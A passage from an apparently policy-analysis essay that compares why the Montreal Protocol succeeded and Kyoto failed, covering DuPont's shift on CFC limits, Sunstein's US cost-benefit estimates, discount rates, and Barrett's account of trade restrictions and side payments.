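Users who could organise got concessions. In 1992 the American delegation, lobbied heavily by chemical, refrigeration and air-conditioning firms, won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. In 1993 American carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars still needed CFCs for servicing, while DuPont planned to stop production in 1994. The government feared that voters would object to higher repair bills and asked DuPont to continue for another year, which it did.

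### What DuPont hoped to gain

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the treaty let DuPont replace a poor business with a better one. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodities whose patents had expired in the 1940s, and DuPont had to give its large customers volume discounts. The substitutes needed difficult chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of new plant, which would keep most competitors out. DuPont planned to sell smaller amounts of several specialised chemicals at much higher prices, and expected total revenue to rise.

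A ban could raise a producer's profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm sells 100 units of a commodity chemical at $1 each and keeps 3%, a profit of $3. If a ban shrinks demand to 40 units, but the replacement sells for $7 and the firm keeps 15%, its revenue is $280 and its profit is $42. This works only if nobody may sell the old chemical, because customers would otherwise keep buying it at $1. *Du Pont*, a campaign report by Greenpeace, quotes Joseph Glass, the director of DuPont's Freon division, as saying that the coming regulation of 70% of a $3 billion world market created "a tremendous market potential".

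Limits could also make the old product more profitable for a while. Suppose each unit of a CFC costs 97 cents to make, and a limit cuts sales from 100 units to 50 and pushes the price from $1 to $2. Profit rises from $3 to $51.50. Cartels seek the same result, but they are usually illegal and their members are tempted to cheat, whereas governments enforce a treaty. Congress anticipated this and, at the urging of environmental groups, put a windfall profits tax on CFCs that took some of the extra revenue. Smith reports that DuPont had held its prices down anyway, so that customers would stay and buy the substitutes.

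The treaty did leave some rivals behind, mainly small producers and those in developing countries. They could not afford the research, and in 1990 the industrial countries refused to make DuPont and others license the new technology. DuPont's large rivals kept up. ICI was only months behind DuPont in selling HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, and the big companies each planned to specialise in particular compounds, which would limit competition between them.

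Much of the expected profit never arrived. European spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the HCFCs the chemical companies offered, and electronics firms gave up CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1992 Greenpeace found a nearly bankrupt refrigerator maker in Germany that was willing to use hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90% of the German household market, which defeated Hoechst's plan to supply HFCs. Falkner concludes that the industry never found a solution in which everybody won, while Maxwell and Briscoe call the large producers joint winners. They disagree partly about the baseline. The large producers probably did worse than they would have with no limits on CFCs, but better than they would have with limits and no substitutes to sell.

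### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont fought limits for more than a decade before it supported them. In the mid-1970s it promised Congress that it would stop making any CFC that credible evidence showed to be a threat to health. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users that opposed EPA's plan for further limits. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case study, asks why the company did not use science, innovation and public–private cooperation to solve the problem in the early 1970s. One reason is that substitutes had no market until limits were expected.

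The prospect of limits returned in 1986. The ozone hole had revived public concern, environmental groups wanted immediate cuts, and EPA officials said that only an 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's scientists ran the models themselves that summer and found that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario. Joe Steed, the Freon division's environmental manager, and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first.

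DuPont most wanted to avoid a purely American rule. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the spray-can ban, while European governments let ICI and Atochem go on selling CFCs for spray cans. A treaty would bind those competitors too. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that no provision would give European producers an advantage. It was therefore choosing between two kinds of regulation, and its preference for a treaty does not mean that it would have preferred either kind to no regulation.

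DuPont's later behaviour does not look like a plan to capture a market. It wanted a transition of 20–30 years, while EPA wanted ten. In February 1988, DuPont told senators who had asked it to stop making CFCs that the science did not justify severe cuts. Weeks later it announced a complete phase-out and said that the treaty's 50% cut was too weak, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported. Between the two statements, an expert panel that included a DuPont scientist reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. DuPont's spending on substitutes also rose after the treaty. Smith found that until 1988 it spent less than half as much on substitutes, relative to sales, as it spent on research across the firm. According to Falkner, it spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. A firm that had engineered the treaty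 for profit would probably have started spending sooner.

Other explanations of DuPont's motives are weaker. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs. But the patents had expired four decades earlier, which explains the low margins but not a change in 1986. DuPont's managers said they simply followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody mentioned money in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had by then been moving towards substitutes for two years.

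From 1986 the science, the threat of American regulation and the hope of profit all pushed DuPont in the same direction, and nobody can measure how much each contributed. The threat of regulation probably started the change, and the hope of profit gave DuPont a reason to help. Without a substitute to sell, it could have gone on paying for delay.

DuPont's habit of cooperating on environmental laws also mattered. Its chairman from 1974, Irving Shapiro, was a lawyer who thought that fighting every such law did the industry no good. Under him, DuPont helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and in 1980 it broke with the chemical industry's association to support a law that made companies pay to clean up toxic waste sites. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this habit as important as the existence of substitutes. If they are right, another company with the same market share and chemistry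 might not have supported international limits on CFCs in 1986.

### Bargaining with a few firms, and being blocked by them

A government can limit a chemical more easily when a few companies make it rather than thousands, because it has fewer parties to persuade and can measure output at the factory. The Montreal Protocol limits production and trade, so nobody had to track the CFCs in millions of new refrigerators each year. The producers already reported their output through their trade association, using a system that DuPont had helped to set up. They could also share the work of testing substitutes for toxicity. When the US government needed another year's supply of CFCs for old cars, it had to ask only one company.

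Producers can also block a rule more easily when there are few of them. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action*. A successful lobbying campaign benefits everyone the rule would hurt, including those who didn't pay for it, so each of them is tempted to let the others pay. Suppose a rule would cost its opponents $100 million in total, and a $5 million campaign would be certain to defeat it. If five firms share the loss equally, each stands to lose $20 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If 100 million households share it equally, each stands to lose $1, and none will bother. In general, a firm that bears a share *s* of a total loss *V* will pay the full cost *C* of a campaign whenever *sV* is larger than *C*.

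Who gains from the rule therefore matters as much as how many firms there are. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, distinguish two situations. In a Stiglerian situation, the regulated firms benefit from the rule and its costs are spread thinly over many people. The name comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit (quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). In an Olsonian situation, the benefits are spread thinly and the costs fall heavily on a few. Oye and Maxwell find that Stiglerian rules tend to be stable, because the firms lobby to keep them, and that Olsonian rules tend to be unstable, because the losers organise better than the many people who gain a little.

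In an Olsonian situation, they propose compensating the losers, which gives them a reason to support the rule. An earlier version of the work, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (Oye and Maxwell 1993), describes a Stiglerian situation as "cartelization by regulation" that can come at the expense of consumers and of firms that want to enter the market.

CFCs had features of both situations, and DuPont's interests changed with the prospects for its substitutes. In 1980 further limits would have cut its sales without creating a market for substitutes, so DuPont organised against them. Public interest had faded by then, and Maxwell and Briscoe think EPA's plan would have stalled even without the Alliance. By 1986 DuPont expected limits and had candidate substitutes, so it supported a treaty. Its share of the world market had hardly changed, from nearly a quarter in the mid-1970s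 to 27% in 1985, so concentration alone cannot explain its change of position.

Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *Governing the invisible commons*, are similarly cautious about any single cause. They coded the features of the ozone problem before and after the treaty came into force, using a framework built for studying shared resources such as fisheries and forests. They count the small number of major producers among the features that favoured cooperation, along with better science and available substitutes, but suggest that success came from a wider set of features acting together. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from one case.

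### ICI and the British government

Like DuPont, Britain's main producer, ICI, was a large chemical company with the means to develop substitutes. Yet Britain and France were the producing countries most reluctant to accept the treaty. The American spray-can ban had helped ICI by shrinking the output of its American rivals while ICI kept its own spray-can customers. In 1986 ICI had more to lose from limits than DuPont did. European producers reluctantly accepted the case for a worldwide limit, but only at a level that allowed some further growth. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

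Britain and France continued to slow European action on CFCs after 1987. The European Community took more than a year to turn the treaty into its own law. In 1989, when Germany wanted to end CFC use by 1995 and the European Commission proposed 1997, Britain, France and Spain held out for 2000. Falkner links such positions to the close ties between European governments and their large firms. On that account, a concentrated industry that opposed limits had a government to argue its case abroad. Germany's industry was also concentrated, but Hoechst was already moving out of cheap bulk chemicals, was under attack from Greenpeace, and had announced that it would stop making CFCs by 1995.

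ICI accepted the end of CFCs once it had substitutes to sell. By spring 1988 one of its managers, Mike Harris, was saying it had long been clear that CFCs would disappear. ICI committed more heavily to HFCs than DuPont or Atochem did, and it told the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. Governments then disagreed over HCFCs, the substitutes that still contained some chlorine, roughly in line with their own producers' investments.

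| Producer and country | Main investment after 1987 | What the government sought on HCFCs in the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont, United States | HCFCs and HFCs | Continued use in large buildings until 2030 |
| Atochem, France | HCFCs and HFCs | The same, in support of the United States |
| ICI, Britain | Mostly HFCs | An early phase-out, with most of Europe |

By the early 1990s, the United States was defending a chemical that damages ozone and Britain was among those trying to end its use. Three countries are a small sample, and environmental campaigns were growing stronger across Europe at the same time, so ICI's investments were probably not the only reason for Britain's position. But ICI's expected earnings changed between 1986 and 1992, while neither ICI nor Britain became less concentrated.

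### Fossil-fuel producers in the 1990s

Parts of the fossil-fuel industry were concentrated when governments negotiated Kyoto. A few Persian Gulf states held much of the world's exportable oil, and a handful of large private companies refined and sold oil products in many countries. Coal mining was more scattered, though it dominated some regional economies. These producers could organise at least as well as the CFC makers, and many in the United States worked through the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that campaigned against binding limits.

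Smith notes that before 1986 DuPont, like several petroleum companies in the 1990s, said the science was too uncertain to justify limits. But DuPont got 2% of its revenue from CFCs, while an oil or coal company got most of its revenue from fuel. DuPont's laboratories also had candidate replacements that it could make with the same skills and some of the same plant, and sell to the same customers. A coal company had no comparable substitute to sell to power stations.

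Some energy firms stood to gain from climate limits. Burning natural gas for electricity releases about half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal, so gas sellers could expect to take customers from coal. Enron, an American energy company that sold gas and hoped to trade emission permits, lobbied for Kyoto. Maxwell and Briscoe call an alliance between environmentalists and firms like these a coalition of "the green and the greedy". In the CFC industry, the greedy included the world's largest producer, which gained largely by replacing its own product, whereas gas companies would gain at the expense of coal producers, who therefore had strong reason to oppose the limits.

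Maxwell and Briscoe describe the costs of preventing climate change as concentrated and the benefits as dispersed, which Oye and Maxwell call an Olsonian situation. The usual argument is instead that the costs of Kyoto fell on almost everyone who used energy. Both descriptions fit, because consumers would have paid higher prices and coal and oil producers would have lost much of their business. Compensating those producers would have cost far more than the $18 million a year that DuPont earned from CFCs, and during the climate talks oil-exporting states did ask for help with lost revenue.

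Step 2 therefore needs a condition. Having few producers makes limits easier to negotiate and check if the leading firms expect to earn more under the limits than under any alternative they think likely, as DuPont did in 1986. If those firms expect only losses, as most coal and oil producers did in 1997, their small number makes it easier for them to fund a campaign against the agreement and win their governments' support.

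## What the United States stood to gain from each treaty

Step 3 of the argument is that the United States expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol even if it cut alone. A country's net gain from an agreement is its own benefits minus its own costs, as its decision-makers estimate them at the time. It has a unilateral gain if its benefits would exceed its costs even if it made the cuts alone. Sunstein argues that estimates like these largely drove American policy on both treaties, and that American policy largely drove the results.

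### Two sets of estimates

Sunstein's Montreal figures come from EPA's 1988 study, and the $21 billion cost covers both CFCs and halons. He compiled the Kyoto figures from a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. All the amounts are present values, in which a dollar counts for less the further in the future it falls.

| Agreement | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net gain | Benefit per dollar of cost |
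|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties complying (billions of 1985 dollars) | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 | about $170 |
| Montreal's cuts, US acting alone (billions of 1985 dollars) | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 | about $65 |
| Kyoto, all parties complying (billions of 1990 dollars) | 12 | 325 | −313 | about $0.04 |
| Kyoto's cuts, US acting alone (billions of 1990 dollars) | about 0 | 325 | about −325 | about $0 |

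EPA's estimate of Montreal's benefits to the United States was 170 times the treaty's costs to the country. Even if only 1% of those benefits, or $36 billion, had been real, the United States would have gained from the treaty. If it had acted alone, its estimated benefits would still have been 65 times its costs. Kyoto's benefits to the United States would have had to be 27 times the estimate to cover its costs.

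The treaties differed much more in their benefits than in their costs. Montreal's expected benefits to the United States were about 300 times Kyoto's, while Kyoto's expected cost was about 15 times Montreal's, or about 13 times after adjusting for inflation between 1985 and 1990. If Montreal had cost $325 billion, the country would still have gained more than $3 trillion, and if Kyoto had cost only $21 billion, the country would still have lost $9 billion. On these figures, Montreal would have been a good bargain for the country as a whole even if substitutes had been expensive. Cheap substitutes mattered more to the firms that had to pay, and so to how hard those firms fought the treaty.

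### Where the Montreal benefits came from

A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancers and cataracts, a clouding of the eye's lens. To calculate the benefits of controls, EPA estimated how strongly each disease responds to extra ultraviolet light, applied the result to the future American population, put a dollar value on each illness and death, and discounted the total. It also counted damage to fish, crops and plastics, but the case rested mainly on health. The projections showed that, without controls, the United States would have more than five million extra skin-cancer deaths by 2165 and more than 25 million extra cataracts. Halving CFC use would reduce those figures to about 200,000 and two million.

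Thomas Moore, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, made an earlier and simpler estimate. He wrote to a White House official in May 1987, four months before governments signed the treaty. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, counted only skin-cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He reported that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 deaths, and a further 30% cut another 78,700. He valued the first step at about $1.3 trillion and put its cost at no more than $13 billion, a benefit-to-cost ratio of roughly 100 to 1.

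Other official estimates of the deaths were higher. EPA's head, Lee Thomas, predicted in December 1987 that the treaty would prevent three million cancer deaths in the United States by 2075, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The estimates covered different periods and groups of people, but even the lowest, Moore's, left a very large margin.

The margin depends heavily on how much a death in the distant future counts today. At a discount rate of *r*, an amount *V* due in *t* years has a present value of *V*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ. Moore's figures work out to a present value of about $1.34 million per death prevented. If the average death lay 50 years ahead, that would equal $3.6 million at the time of death at a 2% rate, or $157 million at a 10% rate. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies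 in those years to use 10%. No regulator valued a life at close to $157 million, so the Council must have used a much lower rate.

Stephen DeCanio, an economist who had worked on the ozone question at the Council, later described this as a moral choice. In *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003), he recalls that officials adopted a principle of "intergenerational neutrality", roughly that harm to later generations counts as much as harm to the present one. On that principle, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. Sunstein accepts that this qualifies his account, because a country that cares this much about Americans born in the next century is not acting on narrow self-interest. Some economists reject the principle, including Viscusi, who argues in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* that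 special low rates for later generations lead to inconsistent decisions.

Unlike ordinary errors in the science, a higher discount rate could threaten the Montreal result. Raising the rate from 2% to 7.5% cuts the weight given to a death 100 years away by a factor of about 190, which exceeds EPA's margin of benefits over costs. Earlier deaths would lose much less weight, so the treaty might still have paid for itself at the higher rate.

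The length of the forecast matters for the same reason. Sunstein also gives rough global figures, based on a 1997 Canadian study that stops at 2060. The study estimates that the treaty would prevent 333,500 skin-cancer deaths, about a third of the number Moore expected in the United States alone. The benefits come to about $1.1 trillion and the costs to $235 billion, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The world still clearly gains at that ratio, but any one country has much less room to gain by acting alone.

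The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* argues that EPA exaggerated the benefits, objecting that nobody has measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. But EPA predicted that rise for a world without controls, so not finding it in a world with controls is weak evidence against the prediction. Later modelling has produced a larger estimate, reported by the Kiowa County Press, that the treaty and its amendments will have prevented 443 million skin cancers in the United States by the end of this century. Sunstein cites 245 million by 2165 for the original terms. The later work is not an independent check, because it came partly from EPA and from ICF, the consulting firm that did much of the 1988 modelling.

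### Why Kyoto looked like a bad bargain

Forecasts of what Kyoto would cost Americans ranged widely. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration expected it to add $70 to $110 to an average family's yearly energy bill by 2010. The Department of Energy projected that electricity prices would rise by 20% to 86%. In an industry-funded study, the forecasting firm WEFA estimated that the treaty would cost $2,700 per household per year and eliminate 2.4 million jobs, figures that Sunstein calls wildly inflated.

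Nordhaus and Boyer found that the cost to the United States depended mostly on how freely countries could trade emission allowances, because trading would let American companies pay for cheap cuts abroad instead of making expensive ones at home. They estimated the cost at $91 billion with worldwide trading, $325 billion with trading among rich countries, and $852 billion with no trading. Even the lowest figure is more than seven times the estimated benefit.

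The $325 billion in Sunstein's table assumes that rich countries trade allowances. It is too low for the row in which the United States acts alone, because no other country would have allowances to sell, so the $852 billion estimate fits better there. He also assumes that acting alone would have brought no benefits, which is probably an underestimate, since American cuts would have reduced warming a little. But even the full $12 billion in benefits would not have changed the conclusion.

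The United States stood to gain little from Kyoto because the treaty would have changed the climate very little. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100. It required modest cuts from rich countries and none from developing countries, and it could not affect gases already in the air. Nordhaus and Boyer also expected warming to harm the United States less than most countries. They estimated that warming of 2.5°C would cost it 0.45% of its national income, compared with 2.83% for western Europe and 4.93% for India, while Russia would gain 0.65%. Worldwide, Kyoto's costs exceeded its benefits by $242 billion, or by about $120 billion after counting eastern Europe's income from selling allowances.

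Nordhaus and Boyer's climate estimates discounted the future at rates based on market returns, well above the rates the ozone officials used. Sunstein says that a lower rate and modest changes in other assumptions could dramatically increase the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the US government valued the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden, and much of the difference came from discount rates.

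The rise from $7 to $190 is a factor of 27, the same as the gap between Kyoto's estimated benefits and costs. But $7 and $190 are not strictly comparable, because the Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, while the other two administrations counted damage worldwide. A country's net gain, as defined here, includes only its own benefits.

### Objections to using the Kyoto estimates

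Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who worked in the American government for most of the 1990s, calls cost-benefit estimates of Kyoto so speculative and incomplete as to be meaningless in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*. Nobody could say how likely a catastrophe was, such as a shutdown of the Gulf Stream, and much of what climate change threatens, including cultures and religious practices, has no sensible price. He adds that the method ignores fairness between countries and cannot deal with harms to third parties because it relies on market prices.

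His last objection is weak, because EPA's ozone study did put a value on harm to third parties that has no market price. His other objections matter less to Sunstein's explanation, which depends only on what officials believed.

Magraw's strongest point is that Kyoto was meant as a first step. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions, so part of Kyoto's value was the chance that it would lead to a broader treaty. Sunstein mentions this possibility but leaves it out of his figures. Closing the $313 billion gap would take, for example, a 10% chance of a later treaty worth $3.1 trillion to the United States. Nordhaus and Boyer put the present cost of climate change to the whole world at about $4 trillion. On their estimates of damage, the hope of a later treaty could hardly have justified Kyoto for the United States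 alone.

The estimates of damage may be too low. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan, writing as officials of the Congressional Budget Office, argue that averaging hides the main reason to limit emissions, which is to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Nordhaus and Boyer represented that risk as a small chance of losing 25% of world income. A 2% chance of such a loss averages out to 0.5% of income, so the model treats it like a certain loss of 0.5%. But people pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires, because they want to avoid ruin. Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments could see limits on emissions the same way.

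They also doubt Sunstein's remedies. He proposed worldwide trading in allowances and generous treatment of poorer countries to bring China and India into an agreement. If China received enough allowances to cover its expected growth, it could sell whatever it did not use, and the United States would have to manage with far fewer. This would improve the bargain for China by transferring income from the United States. It would barely change how much climate damage the United States avoided, since that depends on total emissions, not on where the cuts are made. Side payments raise one country's net gain at another's expense, so they work only when the paying country has a large gain to share. By the estimates in Sunstein's table, the United States had such a gain under Montreal but not under Kyoto.

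### Did the estimates move the decisions?

Both of Sunstein's main sources came out after important decisions. EPA finished its study in August 1988, after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol and the Senate had approved it. Nordhaus and Boyer's book came out three years after the Senate's 95–0 vote on climate treaties, though before President Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. The tables can show that policy matched experts' calculations, but not that the calculations caused it.

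Moore's memo is better evidence, because he wrote it during an argument inside the Reagan administration between EPA, which wanted strong controls, and OMB, which was sceptical. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the Council's study "a major break" in the dispute. The Council was not an environmental agency, and it found that the benefits far outweighed the costs even using industry's own figures.

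American officials probably used the study more to defend their position than to form it. The negotiators had originally called for a freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the near-elimination of the chemicals, which went further than the 20% cut that Moore supported most strongly. He thought the further 30% cut also looked worthwhile, but that the country should wait for another review before making it. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge President Reagan to keep to the original position. Sunstein also quotes Hammitt's judgment that even a qualitative comparison would have been enough to support regulation.

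The Senate votes fit Sunstein's account fairly well. In March 1988 the senators present unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, although it let developing countries wait ten years before cutting. In 1997 the Senate demanded that any climate treaty bind developing countries in the same period as rich ones, a condition the Montreal Protocol did not meet. The treaties differed in other ways too. For example, Montreal, unlike the proposed climate treaty, set a date for developing countries to begin cutting. But the votes suggest that senators objected more strongly to exempting poorer countries when the treaty was expensive and the exempt countries would emit much of the pollution.

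Magraw doubts that cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American policy on Kyoto. He describes the policy as the result of bargaining between agencies with different mandates, and he lists other reasons the United States refused to join. Congress was hostile to regulation and bitterly partisan. The Senate was reluctant to approve environmental treaties of any kind, and had not approved the Law of the Sea convention even though the military, industry and environmental groups supported it. The Bush administration disliked binding international law and had close ties to the oil industry. When one of Magraw's staff asked President Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush answered that it "wouldn't be cool". The remark could reflect a judgment that Kyoto was ineffective or simply a dislike of it.

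Several of these reasons apply mainly to the years after 2001, so they do not explain why no Democratic senator opposed the 1997 resolution. Nor do they explain why Vice President Al Gore, who had helped bring about Kyoto, said the administration would not send it to the Senate without meaningful participation by developing countries. Reagan's administration also disliked regulation, yet it supported Montreal. Magraw is probably right that few officials consulted a formal estimate of Kyoto's net gain. But Sunstein claims only that senators and officials shared a rough sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little, and that this was enough to turn them against it.

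Sunstein himself notes that, on the figures available at the time, Montreal was good for both the United States and the world, and Kyoto was bad for both. A country that cared only about the world's interest would have made the same two choices, so the choices alone cannot show that self-interest was the motive. He answers that officials counted American costs and benefits when they argued about the treaties, as Moore did by including only American deaths. A clearer test would be a treaty that helped the world at a loss to the United States.

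### Skin cancer and the ozone hole

A country's view of what it stands to gain from a treaty can change even when its underlying interests do not. In 1982, members of the American delegation to international ozone talks said they would not have banned CFCs in spray cans if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Four years later, the United States was pressing for deep cuts in CFCs.

New science explains part of the change, and Sunstein thinks the kind of harm mattered too. People could easily imagine skin cancer, which they connect with ordinary pleasures such as sunbathing, and a hole in a protective shield. People tend to judge a danger by how easily examples of it come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In the 1970s Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before any federal ban, at little cost to themselves.

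The estimates of skin-cancer deaths did not directly account for the ozone hole, because the atmospheric models of the time could not reproduce it, but the hole did influence politicians and the public. Step 3 is therefore harder to apply to other problems, because an expert estimate of net gain may not match the gain that voters and politicians perceive. Climate change had no comparable image in 1997. In a 2006 poll that Sunstein cites, Americans ranked it ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer, which was already on course to heal.

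### Europe's reversal

European governments resisted limits on CFCs and then led the campaign for limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the opposite. Sunstein thinks national interest explains both reversals better than any lasting difference in environmental commitment. Controls on CFCs would have cost Britain more than the United States, because the British producer ICI still sold CFCs for spray cans. European voters also showed little interest in ozone until the late 1980s.

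Kyoto was cheaper for Europe than for the United States. By 1997 Germany's emissions were already 10% below 1990, because reunification had closed much of East German industry, and Britain's were 5% below. But the European Union divided its common target of an 8% cut unequally among its members. Germany had to cut 21% and Britain 12.5%, so in 1997 both were less than halfway there. Sunstein concludes that the two countries had promised little or nothing new, but he compares their falls with the common target, although his own table gives the national ones.

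Other members faced harder tasks. Spain was allowed to increase its emissions by 15%, but they had risen by almost 42% by 2003. Austria had to cut its emissions by 13%, but by then they had risen by more than 16%. Self-interest explains less well why these countries accepted their targets. Sunstein suggests that some leaders wanted to look committed or did not expect the targets to bind them, and he allows that some may have wanted to protect the climate. Europe's greater expected damage from warming probably also played a part.

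### Why the United States still wanted a treaty

EPA's figures explain why Sunstein says the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. If the benefits of different countries' cuts add up, the other countries' cuts are worth 3,575 − 1,373 = $2,202 billion to the United States. If the others cut, the United States gets $2,202 billion by free riding and $3,554 billion by joining in. If nobody else cuts, it gets nothing by holding back and $1,352 billion by cutting. Cutting is better by $1,352 billion in both cases, so the country had no reason to cheat on the treaty.

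It still had a strong reason to want one. EPA projected how much of the ozone layer the world would lose in each case.

| | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| US cuts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, it would have reduced ozone loss by about a third in 2050 but hardly at all in 2100, because EPA expected other countries' use of CFCs to keep growing. The treaty made the American benefits 2.6 times as large at no extra cost to the United States. It also gave American producers of substitutes a larger market and spread information about the danger to governments that had given it little attention.

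The United States would have gained from acting alone, but it did not do so on a large scale. Growth in other uses of CFCs had offset its spray-can ban, so it still had a large cut to make, although Sunstein writes that it had essentially met Montreal's terms before the treaty existed. In 1983 it asked other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans, which it had already done, so the proposal would cost it almost nothing more.

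One reason for waiting is that the benefits would go mostly to Americans who would otherwise get skin cancer decades later, or who were not yet born, while the costs would fall at once on companies that made or used CFCs. One of these companies, DuPont, would support limits only if they also bound its European rivals. It was therefore easier for the government to agree to cuts in a treaty than to make them alone, even though the country as a whole stood to gain either way.

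Other countries expected to gain less. European governments had asked only for a freeze, and some would probably not have halved their use unless others did the same. Skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly threatens people with light skin, so many developing countries had less to gain. They also wanted refrigerators and air conditioners as their incomes rose. Sunstein accepts that developing countries' own costs and benefits did not justify cuts and that they needed side payments to take part, while Barrett gives more weight to the treaty's limits on trade with countries that stayed out.

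## Trade measures and payments as a rival explanation

An American net gain cannot explain why every developing country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The economist Scott Barrett argues that they joined because members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and paid poorer countries' costs, which made staying out the worse choice.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must attract members, get them to comply, and demand large cuts. A treaty can easily achieve one or two of these. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention and all of them complied, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

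### Montreal's penalties and payments

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members by the start of 1990, within a year of the treaty coming into force. Members then had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, so that they could stop importing those too. Within five years they had to decide whether they could also ban imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in CFC-113. Experts judged this last ban impractical, and members never adopted it.

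The 1987 text discouraged exports to non-members through the way members counted their consumption. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has a consumption of 90. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so if those 30 tonnes went to non-members, its consumption would count as 120. The 1990 amendment replaced this rule with a ban on such exports. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

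The trade rules punished countries for staying out, and they also reduced leakage. Without them, factories could have moved to a non-member country and sold CFCs back to members. Barrett adds that limiting consumption as well as production also reduced leakage, because a member could not close its own factories and import CFCs instead.

Article 5 gave developing countries their ten-year delay, and from 1990 Article 10 provided for the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into the fund according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own dues. The fund covers developing countries' extra costs, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Barrett reports contributions of $2.27 billion by July 2007. Donors have refilled the fund every three years since, and total contributions are now well over $4 billion. The budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million.

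If the United States had paid the whole $2.27 billion itself, the payment would have been less than 0.1% of the $3.55 trillion net gain it expected, based on EPA's figures. But the money mattered to undecided countries. India at first resisted joining because it planned to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund.

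### What Kyoto had instead

Kyoto had no restrictions on trade with non-members. It sent some money to poorer countries through the Clean Development Mechanism, its scheme for buying credits from projects there, but the scheme paid the market price of a credit, whatever the emissions cut had cost. Barrett gives the example of HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Eliminating it would have cost less than €100 million, and the credits were worth about €4.6 billion more than that. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more of it. Payments from the Multilateral Fund do not create this incentive because they are tied to the cost of the change.

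Kyoto's penalties for non-compliance were also weak. A country that exceeded its 2008–2012 limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand a generous one and cancel out the penalty. It could also leave, as Canada did. Other members could stop the country from trading emission allowances, but some of them would lose as a result, because excluding a large seller would raise the price for buyers and excluding a large buyer would lower it for sellers.

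Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization. When the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat worked because the EU would have gained from carrying it out and only the United States would have lost.

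### Why large coalitions fall apart

Barrett models treaties as self-enforcing agreements, which no member gains by leaving. A simple version extends the earlier two-country example to 100 identical countries, each of which can make one cut that costs it *c* and is worth *b* to every country. As before, a treaty is useful only where *b* is smaller than *c*.

When *k* countries form a coalition and all cut, each member gets *kb* − *c*. So cutting is worthwhile for the coalition only if *kb* is at least *c*, and the stable coalition size is the smallest whole number *k* for which this holds.

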